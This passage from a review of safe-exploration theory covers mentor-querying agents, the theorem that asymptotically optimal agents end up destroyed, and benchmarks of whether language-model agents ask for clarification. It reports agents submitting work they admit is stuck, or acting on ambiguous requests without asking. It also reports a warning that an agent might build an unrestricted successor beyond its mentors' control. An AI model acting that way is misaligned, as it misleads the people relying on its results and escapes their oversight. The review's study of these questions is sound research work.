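2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis that it still holds. If the mentor might take the action under all of them, the agent takes it. If the mentor would never take it under one of them, the agent makes a query and the mentor acts instead.
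3. It updates its probabilities on what happened and on what the mentor chose.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The check in the second step works because the mentor never enters a trap, so any action the mentor might take under some hypothesis must be safe under that hypothesis. The random draw makes the agent explore, because the agent sometimes plans as if an optimistic hypothesis were true. The agent asks only when it wants to do something that it cannot show to be safe, rather than comparing its own worst-case value with an estimate of the mentor's, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does.

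Suppose the household robot passes the hallway switch every evening and gives equal probability to two hypotheses. Under the lamp hypothesis, the switch works a lamp, and the resident presses it on 30% of evenings. Under the damage hypothesis, pressing the switch would do permanent damage, and the resident never presses it. When the robot draws the lamp hypothesis, it would press the switch, but the resident would never do so under the damage hypothesis, so the robot lets the resident choose. When it draws the damage hypothesis, it leaves the switch alone without asking, because the resident might leave it alone under either hypothesis.

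If the resident presses the switch, the robot can rule out the damage hypothesis and press the switch itself from then on. Each time the resident leaves the switch alone, the lamp hypothesis becomes less probable. With η at 5%, the robot discards the lamp hypothesis after the resident has left the switch alone nine times. If the switch controls a lamp, there is a 4% chance (0.7⁹) that the robot will wrongly discard that hypothesis. The robot asks about the switch at most nine times.

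Let h be the agent's planning horizon, which is 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ. Kosoy proved that total regret relative to the best possible policy grows no faster than h^(3/4). With high probability, the number of queries grows no faster than h^(1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times longer therefore multiplies the bound on total regret by 1,000 and the bound on queries by 10, while the bound on regret per step falls to a tenth. In the 2017 version, the number of queries could grow as h^(2/3).

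The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and that one of the hypotheses is true. Multiplying the number of hypotheses by ten makes the bound on regret more than thirty times larger. The designer must also set the agent's parameters for a particular horizon in advance.

The agent still takes what Kosoy calls "calculated risks". It discards hypotheses whose probability is below a threshold η, and one of them may be the only one that identifies a trap. The threshold shrinks in proportion to h^(−1/4), where h is the horizon, so for 100 million steps it is about 1%, apart from a factor that depends on the problem. Cohen and Hutter's agent with β at 0.99999 would take a far less probable danger seriously. The chance of falling into a trap approaches zero as the horizon grows, but it may be above zero for any given horizon.

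### What the mentor has to know

A mentor who never enters a trap must in some sense know where the traps are. Kosoy conceded in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that expecting this of a human is unrealistic, but argued that every design needs some such knowledge, as the Heaven or Hell problem illustrates. A designer can reasonably ask only that the agent make the best use of what people already know.

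Kosoy also proved a result for a mentor who has only uncertain beliefs about the world. If the agent expects those beliefs to be well calibrated, it eventually does about as well as they allow. The mentor's mistakes then limit the agent too. For example, if the resident wrongly believes the switch is harmless, the robot has no reason to think otherwise.

A reader of the 2017 post asked why the agent wouldn't let the mentor choose every time, since any action might be a trap. Kosoy answered with an example of three actions. One is a trap, one gives no reward and one gives a reward of 1. The mentor almost never takes the first but takes the second nearly as often as the third. The agent watches for a while, then keeps taking the action the mentor chose most often. If it let the mentor choose forever, it would earn only about half the possible reward, while the remaining risk of a trap when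 it acts alone becomes negligible over a long horizon.

### Has the mentor done this somewhere similar?

Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, which suits an agent like a robot surgeon that never sees exactly the same patient twice. They give the agent no prior knowledge of how the world works and never reset it. The agent doesn't observe its rewards and learns only from a mentor, who shows it on request what to do in the current state.

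Each state is a point in a space of n dimensions, where the dimensions might be the size, density and location of a spot on an X-ray. Plaut and colleagues assume that knowledge carries over between nearby points, which they call local generalisation. Let π(s) be the action the mentor would take in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if the agent takes action a in state s. Then for any two states s and s′,

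|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

The left side is how much the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes if the agent does what the mentor would do in the other state instead of what the mentor would do here. If L is 0.2 and the states are 0.1 apart, the change is at most 2 percentage points. SafeOpt relies on a similar limit, but its designer has to supply L, which this agent doesn't need to know.

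The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's action in each new state. It looks through its stored answers for states in which the mentor took that same action. If the nearest of these is within a distance ε of the current state, the agent takes the predicted action. If not, it asks the mentor, does as the mentor shows, and stores the answer. The agent may therefore have to ask even in a familiar state. For example, a robot that has often seen the resident leave a switch alone must still ask before pressing it.

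### From few mistakes to little regret

Plaut and colleagues start their proof from a learner that faces no danger and strengthen it in three steps, which they call reductions. The numbers below are for a million steps and states that vary in one dimension, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The starting learner predicts the mentor's action at every step and then receives the correct answer. If the mentor's policy is simple enough, the learner makes very few mistakes. In the first reduction, it receives the answer at only about 31,600 of the million steps, chosen at random. Because it gets about 1/32 as much feedback, it may make about 32 times as many mistakes.

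The second reduction adds the familiarity check, with ε set to 0.001. The learner can still make mistakes, but each is an action the mentor took in a state at most 0.001 away, so it raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.001 × L. With 32 mistakes, the total increase is at most about 0.03 × L. As the planned number of steps grows, the agent makes more mistakes, but ε shrinks faster than that number grows, so the total approaches zero. The total matters because a low average risk per step can still add up to near-certain disaster.

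The third reduction applies the same algorithm to a world where actions determine later states. An early mistake could now deprive the agent of all its later reward, so the regret may be as large as the total from the second reduction multiplied by about the number of steps. That is about 31,600 × L, or roughly 3% of a million if L is 1.

The third reduction depends on the agent not seeing any payoffs. The agent therefore behaves the same way whatever the payoffs are, so the guarantee from the second reduction holds for all payoffs that generalise locally. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent the chances of moving to particular states. An agent that does nearly as well as its mentor on all of these must reach much the same states as the mentor would, and so earn nearly the same reward.

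### How the cost grows with dimension

For T steps in n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set the threshold ε to T^(−1/(n + 1)). They proved that regret and the number of queries grow no faster than T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This exponent is always below 1, so average regret per step and the share of steps with a query approach zero as T grows.

| | One dimension | Nine dimensions |
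|---|---|---|
| Power of T | 3/4 | 19/20 |
| Threshold ε for a million steps | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Bound as a share of a million steps | 3.2% | 50% |
| Steps until the bound is 10% | 10,000 | 10²⁰ |
| Steps until the bound is 1% | 100 million | 10⁴⁰ |

In nine dimensions, an agent that takes one step per second would need about three trillion years to bring the bound down to 10%, because it needs a stored answer near every state it might meet. If each dimension runs from 0 to 1, spacing the answers 0.001 apart requires about a thousand answers in one dimension and about 10²⁷ in nine. The agent therefore has to use a much wider threshold in nine dimensions, so it asks more often and copies the mentor from less similar states.

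The bound may be so weak for reasons other than irreversibility. In 2012, Ortner and Ryabko obtained a bound with the same exponent for infinite worlds in which an agent can recover from any error. The bound also covers the worst case, and an agent whose states cluster in a small part of the space might need far fewer queries. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with recorded examples so that it doesn't have to learn the whole space by asking. They say the present algorithm is not ready for practical use.

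The promise that an agent will need to ask only a limited number of questions also depends on the mentor's policy being simple enough to learn. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues proved that in general an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if local generalisation holds and the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty.

A learnable policy might be a doctor's rule of removing every spot above a certain size. Each answer from the doctor narrows the range in which the cut-off could lie, so if patients vary naturally, fewer and fewer have spots within that range. An adversary who chose each patient could keep picking ones whose spots fall inside it. The theorem therefore requires either a policy that an agent could learn even against such an adversary, or states that are spread widely enough. The agent must also know in advance which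 class the mentor's policy belongs to.

### Matching the mentor or beating the mentor

The two designs ask different things of the mentor and offer different things in return.

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the mentor must do | Avoid every trap and sometimes take a best action | Follow a fixed policy from a known, learnable class |
| Regret is relative to | The best possible policy | The mentor's policy |
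| Is the agent sure to improve on a poor mentor? | Yes, over a long enough horizon | No |
| States | Finitely many | Infinitely many |

Suppose a delivery robot's mentor takes a safe detour on 99 trips out of 100 and an equally safe shortcut on the remaining trip. Kosoy's agent can learn from that one trip that the shortcut is safe, and will then take it every time. If the mentor always takes the detour, Kosoy's guarantee no longer applies, because the mentor never takes the best action. Plaut and colleagues' agent learns to take the detour, and because it never sees rewards, it has no evidence that the shortcut would be better.

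Plaut and colleagues don't require the mentor to be safe, and an agent that matches a careless mentor will be careless too. Their measure of regret does include the damage an agent does by departing from its mentor, because it compares the rewards that the mentor and the agent earn in separate runs from the same starting state. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that goes to hell while its mentor goes to heaven earns less than the mentor at every later step, and all of that loss counts as regret.

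The strongest claim for this view was that the agent can fully pursue reward and still ask only a limited number of questions. Kosoy's theorem supports that claim for small worlds with few hypotheses, but in the unbounded world of Plaut and colleagues, the agent imitates its mentor instead of pursuing reward.

A third design, proposed by Maillard and colleagues in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), lets the learner specify a policy and ask to see what would happen if someone followed it. In a large class of worlds with traps, their measure of regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the amount of requested experience grows only with the logarithm. Going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies regret by about 32 but only doubles the requested experience. This could suit an agent with a good simulator, but in surgery, for example, nobody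 could demonstrate a fatal operation on request. Plaut and colleagues add that the bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and that in the worst case both regret and requested experience grow in proportion to the number of steps.

### Similar states with different dangers

An agent that relies on similarity is in danger when two situations look alike but differ in what is safe. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. But suppose the risk rises abruptly above 3 mm, and a doctor has left a 3 mm spot alone. If an agent with a threshold of 0.2 mm predicts that the doctor would also leave a 3.1 mm spot alone, it doesn't ask, because the matching answer is only 0.1 mm away.

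A smaller threshold helps if the danger rises steeply with size, without a sudden jump. If leaving the larger spot alone lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 90 percentage points, local generalisation can still hold with L at 9 per millimetre. The bound on regret is then nine times as large as with L at 1, but over a longer horizon the threshold falls below 0.1 mm and the agent asks. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, no value of L is large enough, because two spots on either side of the jump can be closer in size than any threshold.

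Plaut and colleagues reply that the problem is describing a spot by its size alone. A better description would treat the two spots as dissimilar, because only one is above the critical size. They add that the agent doesn't need this description written out, as long as it can measure how far the current state is from the nearest relevant state it has asked about.

This reply shows that the theorem can cover such cases, but it leaves open how the agent would learn to measure distance correctly. To treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm as far apart, the agent would already need the information that something important changes between them, which is what it needed to learn from the doctor. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm must measure distance perfectly and that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still a major open problem. Existing detectors have had mixed results in tests with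 agents.

The hallway switch is a similar case. A robot that asks doesn't need the warning that safe exploration depends on, because the resident can tell it what the switch does. But if the flat has two identical switches side by side and the robot has seen the resident press the one for the lamp, it may press the one for the freezer without asking.

### When nobody can answer

A mentor may be slow to reply or unavailable. Plaut wants an agent to do nothing, or follow a safe fallback policy, until help arrives. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies what such an agent can learn if help never comes.

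The agent already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. For each new input, it can commit to that policy or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing about what committing would have given. Committing gives a reward of at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing changes only gradually between similar inputs. The agent measures how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from a known good case.

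Liaw and Plaut first prove that caution is necessary. If inputs can be so unusual that their average distance from the good case is infinite, then for some rewards an agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. They also prove that caution isn't always enough. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, all at a distance of 1,000, and the reward for committing can fall by 1 per unit of distance. Committing might then give 1 every time or −999 every time, which is the Heaven or Hell problem without a mentor. An agent that tries it once risks losing 999, and one that never tries it may miss 1,000.

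The algorithm takes a middle course between these extremes. It divides the inputs near the good case into small regions and commits in each one until it has enough evidence that committing there loses reward. Farther out, it always abstains. The trusted area is larger when the agent has more rounds ahead of it. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed source, the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but this bound also becomes much weaker as the number of dimensions rises. The method resembles exploration within a safe set, except that the agent accepts limited losses to find out where its policy works.

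Two papers from 2026 measure the downside of abstaining in a simpler task, in which a learner labels inputs one at a time. Some inputs come from a fixed but unknown source, and an adversary plants the rest. The learner may abstain, but abstaining on an input from the source is needless and counts against it. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* proves that for any α between 0 and 1, some adversary can force the learner to make either about T to the power α mistakes or about T to the power 1 − α needless abstentions over T inputs. Ignoring constant factors, a learner that wants fewer than about 32 mistakes over a million inputs may have to abstain needlessly about 31,600 times.

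*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (November 2026) examines whether a learner does worse if it never sees the labels of inputs on which it abstains. A cautious agent is in a similar position, because it learns nothing from the actions it avoids. The paper's algorithm does nearly as well without those labels as with them when the adversary fixes its plan in advance. It records every input, labelled or not, and still learns of all its mistakes because the true label follows every prediction. An agent facing a trap could not rely on this method, because its first mistake might leave it unable to continue.

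## Whether an agent can learn to act optimally without risking ruin

Proponents of all four views accept that a single mistake can be final, but they disagree about how well an agent should have to perform. The most ambitious standard is that it should eventually act as well as possible in whatever environment it faces. In the paper that introduced Mentee, Cohen and colleagues proved that, under one assumption about its environment, an agent that meets this standard will end up destroyed or incapacitated.

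### Two definitions of eventual optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of the standard. Both compare the agent's policy with the best policy that someone who knew the environment could follow from the same point on. Let hₜ be the history after t steps, V*(hₜ) the value of that best policy, and V^π(hₜ) the value of the agent's own policy, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent's shortfall is then

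V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ).

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall approaches zero in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall so far approaches zero. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that can earn 1 or 0 at each step and chooses the 0 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 20 mistakes in its first million steps, so its average shortfall approaches zero. But with a discount factor of 0.9, its shortfall is at least 0.1 at every mistake, however late, so the agent isn't strongly optimal.

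Both versions have the same flaw as Hutter's count of wrong decisions. An agent caught in a trap has a shortfall of zero, so it counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this and thought it unavoidable for learning agents in environments with traps. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, recommends taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt" for this reason.

### Which agents meet the standard

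An agent that weighs the value of information fails to meet the standard in some computable environments (those a computer program could simulate), because it stops exploring once further experiments no longer look worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the reward will stay at 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores early on.

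If a try fails at step 100, however, the agent puts the chance that the action will ever yield a reward at only 1 in 103. Another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts yielding rewards at step 1,000, the agent will get half the reward it could for the rest of its life. Cohen and colleagues still consider its decision to stop trying reasonable.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent with a computable discount function can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop taking "down" many times in a row, because the lost reward would keep its shortfall from converging to zero. If the agent is deterministic, one can work out a step after which it never makes such a run again. Now suppose another environment is identical except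 that a long enough run of "down" after that step unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent behaves the same way in both environments, so it never discovers the larger reward.

An agent that acts partly at random can avoid this problem, because its chance of exploring can approach zero while the number of times it explores keeps growing. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores about 7 times in its first thousand steps and 14 times in its first million, and the total has no limit. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) used this idea in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* to build Inq, the first agent known to be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more, and the proof assumes it does not become more and more far-sighted. Mentee uses nearly the same rule to decide when to defer to its mentor,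 and the mentor does the exploring.

### Why such an agent has to try everything

The destruction theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, for any event, including the agent's own destruction, a strongly optimal agent will with probability 1 either make the event happen or reach a point after which it is inaccessible.

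The proof starts by showing that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the household robot has pressed a switch a hundred times, gained nothing, and will never press it again. Some computable environment matches everything the robot has seen, but gives maximal reward forever after the 101st press. In that environment, the robot's shortfall would never approach zero, because it isn't already getting near-maximal reward. A strongly optimal agent's shortfall must approach zero in every computable environment, so it must press again. The same argument applies after the 101st press and every later one.

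The standard applies even if the robot considers this environment extremely unlikely. The argument applies to plans as well as single actions, so the agent must carry out every computable plan, of any length, infinitely often from every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

If one of those plans is dangerous, the agent will eventually be destroyed. Suppose a plan has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The agent has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand tries and about a 0.005% chance of surviving ten thousand. With infinitely many tries, its chance of survival is zero.

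Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to settle the question.

### What counts as destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues leave the meaning of "destroyed" open because their theorem holds for any event. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. They also suggest counting a history as destruction if a chosen person would say the agent had been destroyed.

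An agent is called "incapacitated" if its own destruction stops being accessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps meeting some recognisable situation in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues reason that a real-world agent that can no longer destroy itself must have lost a great deal of ability. They compare such an agent to a patient in a mental hospital who isn't allowed a pen. They don't apply the word to a chess program, which could never destroy itself.

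This definition includes some harmless cases because, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, an event can become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with real incapacity. If engineers kept making a robot sturdier, so that its greatest chance of destroying itself fell towards zero, it would count as incapacitated although it could still do its work. The theorem shows that an asymptotically optimal agent cannot stay safe by its own restraint while destroying itself remains easy. Because of the harmless cases, it doesn't show that every such agent is eventually destroyed or disabled.

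Cohen and colleagues proved a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents. Such an agent can keep meeting dangerous situations without ever destroying itself, but only if the share of its time spent in them shrinks toward zero.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns agents that must do well in every computable environment, including those where a switch does something different on the 101st press. A robot that assumes a switch always does the same thing rules out those environments, so it can press the switch once and stop. Its designer no longer has to make it try everything, but the robot may miss a real change, such as an electrician rewiring the hallway.

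The theorem also doesn't specify how long destruction takes. Suppose an agent tries a dangerous action with probability 1/t at step t, and each try has a 1% chance of destroying it. The agent will almost certainly destroy itself eventually, but it has an 81% chance of surviving its first billion steps and a 10% chance of surviving its first 10¹⁰⁰. This agent explores too rarely to be optimal in every computable environment, so the example doesn't show how long Inq would last. In the grid experiment with Mentee, Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents fell into traps during the test.

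An agent that is sure of near-maximal reward forever can stop exploring. But all three agents in that experiment explore in a way that keeps them trying everything even then, so the assumption about heaven matters less than it might seem.

### What recovery, knowledge or help would change

Plaut and colleagues group approaches to the Heaven or Hell problem by what they assume. Some assume that the agent can recover from any error, others that it has enough prior knowledge to avoid fatal errors, and others that it can get help.

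An agent can still try everything without permanent harm if every error is recoverable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines recoverability by comparing an agent that has followed the best policy from the start with one that follows the worst policy for t steps and then switches to the best. The environment is recoverable if the difference in the value they can still expect approaches zero as t grows. Suppose recovering from any mistake takes up to 50 steps. A mistake can then lose the agent half of the value it could otherwise expect if it plans about 100 steps ahead, but only about 0.5% if it plans 10,000 steps ahead. In general, the agent therefore has to plan further ahead over time.

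In a recoverable environment, an agent whose expected shortfall approaches zero also has regret that grows more slowly than time, if its discounting meets mild conditions. Asymptotic optimality is then a sensible standard, because the best policy from the agent's current position earns nearly as much as the best policy from the start.

Regular resets have a similar effect, but only if they repair the world as well as restart the agent. Restarting the household robot would not save the food in the freezer. Plaut and colleagues treat asymptotic optimality as a less obvious member of the same group because it does not count the agent's past losses.

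An agent can do without the ability to recover from mistakes if it already knows which actions are fatal or has a policy that is certainly safe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues point out that some results for agents without help assume that the agent knows a policy that meets the safety limits with room to spare, observes how unsafe each action was, and is reset from time to time.

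An agent with help can get the knowledge from someone else while it learns. Kosoy's guarantee for worlds with traps doesn't contradict the destruction theorem, because the agent considers only a finite list of hypotheses and relies on its mentor to avoid fatal actions. For general computable environments, the strongest guarantee Cohen and colleagues knew of that didn't also doom the agent was that it would match a mentor.

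Cohen and colleagues compare these arrangements to childhood. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly recoverable, so that the child might break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, accept the theorem but choose a different standard, which requires their agent to do as well as the best of several mentors. The agent considers rewards from −L to 1 possible, where L is large, but the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. If L is 99, even a reward of 0 is 99% of the way up the range. After a long run of rewards between 0 and 1, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, by its own estimate, a great deal to lose. This resembles the exception for heaven, in which an agent already has nearly the most it could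 get.

The agent maximises ordinary expected reward, but a mentor takes over whenever the best value it expects is −1 or less. Suppose a new situation has probability p of leading to a reward of −L forever and otherwise leads to the maximum reward of 1. Its expected value is 1 − (L + 1)p, so a mentor takes over if p is at least 2/(L + 1). This threshold is 2% when L is 99 and two in a million when L is 999,999.

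Mentors also take over at random times, so that the agent can learn from them. In the version that Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, a period of mentor control begins with probability t^(−1/3) at step t and lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. The agent does become self-sufficient, but very slowly. With γ at 0.99, mentors are in charge about 70% of the time around the millionth step, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth.

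Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the number of steps at which the agent falls clearly short of its best mentor grows little faster than T^(2/3) over T steps. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent had no such rate. Ebtekar and Cohen also proved that if L is large enough, the agent is never the first to cause an event that a short program can recognise. Cohen and Hutter's version of this guarantee held only with high probability, and their bound also depended on how complex the environment was.

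Like asymptotic optimality, the performance guarantee evaluates the agent from its current situation, so an agent in a trap would match its mentors because they could do no better from there. Only the safety guarantee protects the agent from traps, and only if the mentors don't cause the disaster themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen note that a mentor may have to take over in a situation that other policies created. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The full agent isn't computable, and it rejects harmless new events along with harmful ones.

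### The guarantees side by side

The table compares representative designs from the four views with Inq, which belongs to none of them.

| Design | Guarantee | Relative to | Main assumptions | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try everything (Inq) | Shortfall approaches zero | Best policy from the agent's present position | Computable environment, limited far-sightedness | Lasting safety, unless destruction becomes inaccessible |
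| Weigh the value of information | Highest expected reward | The agent's own beliefs | Sensible prior | Any assurance of finding the best policy or avoiding traps |
| Explore within a safe set (SafeOpt) | Near-best result with a low chance of any unsafe trial | Best decision reachable through safe ones | Known safe start, gradual changes in safety | Better options beyond an unsafe gap |
| Pessimism with a mentor (Cohen and Hutter) | Eventually at least matches the mentor and probably never sets a harmful precedent | Mentor, from the agent's present position | True environment among the agent's models, safe mentor | Harmless novelty, any time limit on learning |
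| Golden Handcuffs (Ebtekar and Cohen) | Rarely falls short of the mentors and never causes a simple new event first | Best mentor, from the agent's present position | True environment among the agent's models, safe mentors, large L | Harmless novelty, computability |
| Ask when unsure, finite world (Kosoy) | Regret per step approaches zero | Best possible policy | True hypothesis on a finite list, mentor who avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Complete safety over any given horizon |
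| Ask when unsure, infinite world (Plaut and colleagues) | Regret per step approaches zero | Mentor's policy from the same start | Similar states call for similar actions, learnable mentor | Improvement on the mentor, fast learning in many dimensions |

No design in the table guarantees both optimal performance and safety without prior knowledge or a mentor. The Heaven or Hell problem shows that none could, at least when regret is counted from the start. Asymptotic optimality avoids that problem by ignoring past losses, but the destruction theorem shows that it doesn't make an agent safe.

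### Disagreements about facts and about trade-offs

Many of the disagreements are about facts that a designer could check for a particular task, such as whether the agent can recover from its mistakes, whether safety changes gradually, and whether a mentor ever takes the best action. The answers differ between a race car on a test track and a robot surgeon, so which view is right can depend on the task.

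Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, including the odds of a bad result. In the ten-round example with a trap, an agent that maximises expected reward tries the unknown option if it is more than about 56% likely to be good. A designer might refuse to try it even at 99% if the bad result would be a patient's death.

A supporter of weighing the value of information can reply that the reward was wrong. If the trap counted as −1,000 instead of 0, the same agent would try the option only if it were more than about 99.6% likely to be good. This reply works when designers can name the possible disasters in advance and say how bad each one is. Cohen and Hutter designed their agent for dangers that nobody has thought of, so this disagreement is again partly about how much designers can foresee, which is a factual question.

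Golden Handcuffs attaches one large loss, L, to simple new events, so nobody has to list them, but the designer still has to choose L. Each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises a disaster doubles the L that the proof requires. Doubling L roughly quadruples several terms in the bound on the agent's shortfalls. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will be needed to find out whether any setting is both safe and useful enough for real tasks.

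## Whether agents know when to ask and people can answer

Asking a mentor can replace exploration only if the agent notices when it needs help and gets a good answer. Proofs about agents that ask for help assume much of this. For example, Kosoy's mentor never enters a trap, and Plaut and colleagues warn that an agent will ask for help too often unless it can accurately identify unfamiliar situations. Experiments can show how closely real agents and people meet these assumptions. Most of the recent experiments test language-model agents, which follow written instructions by running code or operating software.

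### Handing over to an expert

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent can tell when to give up control. Each agent first mastered a set of training tasks alone, then faced changed versions of them, such as larger mazes, harder video-game levels, or blocks in new colours for a robot arm to stack. At every step, a rule decided whether the agent or an expert program would act. For each step the expert took, the researchers deducted a set fraction of the average reward per action. They varied that fraction from 0 to 1, so a rule scored badly if it gave the expert control too rarely or too often.

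One study compared 23 ways of finding a rule for when an agent should hand over control, testing them in 19 environments. Some rules had the agent hand over when it had little confidence in its chosen action, and others when a detector classed the scene as unlike the training data. No method was best in more than 3 environments. Handing over at random, with a frequency tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The confidence rules did significantly better than the detector in 10 environments, which casts some doubt on designs that rely on an agent recognising unfamiliar states.

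Danesh and colleagues also trained rules in the changed environments with the expert present, which would not be possible before an agent entered them. These rules did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments, so the signs that an agent needed help could be learned. In 15 environments, a rule that could see the agent's surroundings did better than one that used only the agent's internal signals. They suggest that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't develop easily usable internal signals of its own uncertainty.

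### Questions that agents don't ask

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps in the instructions for each of 300 coding and database tasks. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", but the instructions don't define "quick". The agent can ask a simulated person, who supplies the missing fact if the question is about one of the gaps and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. The agent cannot pass a task without filling every gap. The table shows the share of tasks that each model passed in at least one of three attempts.

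| Model and task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps filled | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
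| GPT-5.4, coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

Filling most of the gaps isn't enough. An agent with a 61% chance of filling each of four gaps fills all four only about 14% of the time. An agent also can't collect its questions at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 filled 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

The models failed for different reasons. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. Claude often did notice, and in 45% of one class of its failures, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A designer could perhaps fix this by making the agent ask whenever its reasoning shows doubt, but that wouldn't help an agent that doesn't doubt its wrong beliefs.

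Timing also matters, because an agent that asks late may already have done something it can't undo. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a 2026 study of clarification timing, tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through.

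An agent can have a high success rate even if it often fails to ask when it should. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents had to pick an item on a website for a user whose request could fit more than one. The agent ended with the right item in 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those 78, it chose while the request was still ambiguous and happened to be right. It waited for a reply that resolved the ambiguity in only 3.

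Newer models ask somewhat more, though their questions are often poor. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 44 kinds of user and rewrote 74 tasks in those users' words, sometimes leaving out requirements. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. None of the other seven models asked in more than 5%. Across the whole benchmark, the nine models asked 609 questions, of which 24% were about something the user had omitted and 53% were about something the user had already said. GPT-6 Astra's task completion fell when users rewrote the requests, and requiring it to ask a question was not enough to restore it.

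### Asking too much

An agent that asks about everything is safe in one sense but saves nobody any work. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) write that a question interrupts a person and holds up the task until the reply comes, and that too many questions make people trust the agent less. They removed information from long tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, then ran agents on them to see which omissions mattered. In some versions, agents could reliably work out what was missing, so they didn't need to ask. GPT-5.2 asked too many questions, while the Gemini models asked too few.

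They also found that vague wording can be harder for an agent to handle than a missing detail. An agent told to use "the file" may confidently choose the wrong one, but if the instruction doesn't mention a file, the agent may notice the omission.

Asking more questions helps agents only up to a point. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), agents handled simulated requests from airline and retail customers. Allowing two questions shortened the conversations but did not change the success rate. Allowing a moderate number raised the success rate from about 15% to over 21%. Allowing more than 16 made the conversations longer without a matching gain in success.

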